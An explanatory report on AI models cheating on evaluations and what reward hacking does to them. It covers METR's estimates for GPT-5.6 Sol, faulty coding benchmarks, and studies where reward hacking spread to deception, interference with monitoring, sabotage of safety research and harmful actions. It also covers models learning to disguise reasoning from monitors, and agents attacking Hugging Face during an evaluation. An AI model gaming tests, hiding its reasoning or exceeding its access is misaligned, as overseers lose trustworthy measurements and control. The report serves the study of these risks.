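### How cheating changes an estimate of ability

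METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

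| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The three rules can give very different success rates. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four tasks are dropped, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the four tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could, but nobody knows, because it didn't try. Dropping the tasks isn't neutral either, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of the resulting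 interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum, because METR would have counted any cheating it failed to detect as honest success. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

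METR also found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible and that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of its own. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. The rate of detected cheating is a proxy for actual cheating, and developers who train models to lower it may get less cheating or better-hidden cheating. According to Rogero, cheating has become better hidden in training that uses monitors to read a model's written reasoning. These monitors help to catch cheating, but when developers build them into the training reward, models can learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating.

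### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for AI programmers, has 500 problems from open-source projects, each with a description of a fault and a set of tests that the model can't see. The best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

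They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were missing from the description. One problem is to make a tool take account of the type annotations in a program, but the tests require a new function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. For example, one description covers a single bug in mathematical software, but the tests cover three.

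About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer who knew nothing about the tests could score at most about 84%, which is not far above the best score at the time.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data included material about the answers. On one problem, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Benchmark scores were therefore too low for models that solved a problem in their own way and too high for models that remembered the official answer. The audit would also have missed most tests that were too lenient, because it covered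 only problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a researcher's final judgement found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Many of the tests again rejected correct work, but some passed incomplete fixes. The engineers judged that passing incomplete fixes was the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

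The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 of the 731. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. OpenAI's figures don't show how. Lenient tests could account for some of these passes. The model may also have retrieved known solutions, as Cursor found Claude Opus 4.8 often did on the same benchmark. The 80.3% score therefore reflects both tasks that rejected good work and tasks that accepted bad work, and the two errors may not cancel out.

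### What else changes in the model

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model that games its tests also behaves worse in other respects. In one experiment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its reward and then trained it on real programming tasks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but according to Rogero's summary, deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research also increased drastically. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A company that checked the model only by chatting with it might have concluded that the problem was solved.

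The mitigation that worked better is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit the reward, but because it is following instructions, training doesn't reward it for defying them. Strict instructions against cheating had the opposite effect, as The Decoder's headline indicates. This makes some sense, because a model rewarded for cheating after such an instruction has practised disobedience as well as cheating.

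Rogero adds that nobody understands well why inoculation works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that the researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. Inoculation also doesn't fix the proxy, so a model that has learned to pass tests without solving the problem will still write software that doesn't work.

Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. A later experiment came somewhat closer to ordinary training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were exploitable. They think a training run could plausibly look like this if the company made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

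In simulations, the resulting model took seriously harmful actions when they would satisfy a grader or raise its score. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no harmful act would have earned a high reward. The model in the 2025 study sabotaged research, but Qi and colleagues found no evidence that this one did. The other behaviours a model learns therefore seem to depend on how it learned to cheat. The newer model's misalignment may be harder to detect, because the model would have done well on most ordinary tests of its behaviour.

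### Flawed proxies and weak containment

A flawed proxy rewards a model for cheating. How much the cheating harms others depends on containment, the barriers that limit what the model can reach. In the GPT-4o case, however, the model only answered the people who wrote to it, so no barrier would have prevented the harm, which came from what the training rewarded. Much the same is true of the software in *SpecBench* that passed its visible tests but failed in realistic use.

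In coding tasks, the access a model needs for honest work can also let it cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, honest tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their honest performance and stopped them from editing the tests. They could still write code that recognised a test and gave it a special answer, because this requires only the access they need for their work.

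In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. Better barriers can protect outsiders from such agents, but they don't change what the agents are trying to do.

The experiment by Qi and colleagues helps to tell the two causes apart because it compared the model before and after training taught it to cheat. In the simulations, the earlier version never made an unauthorised attack, while the later one did so repeatedly. The difference came from the training, and stronger barriers would have reduced the damage but not prevented it entirely. For real incidents, Qi and colleagues call cheating in training only a plausible risk factor.
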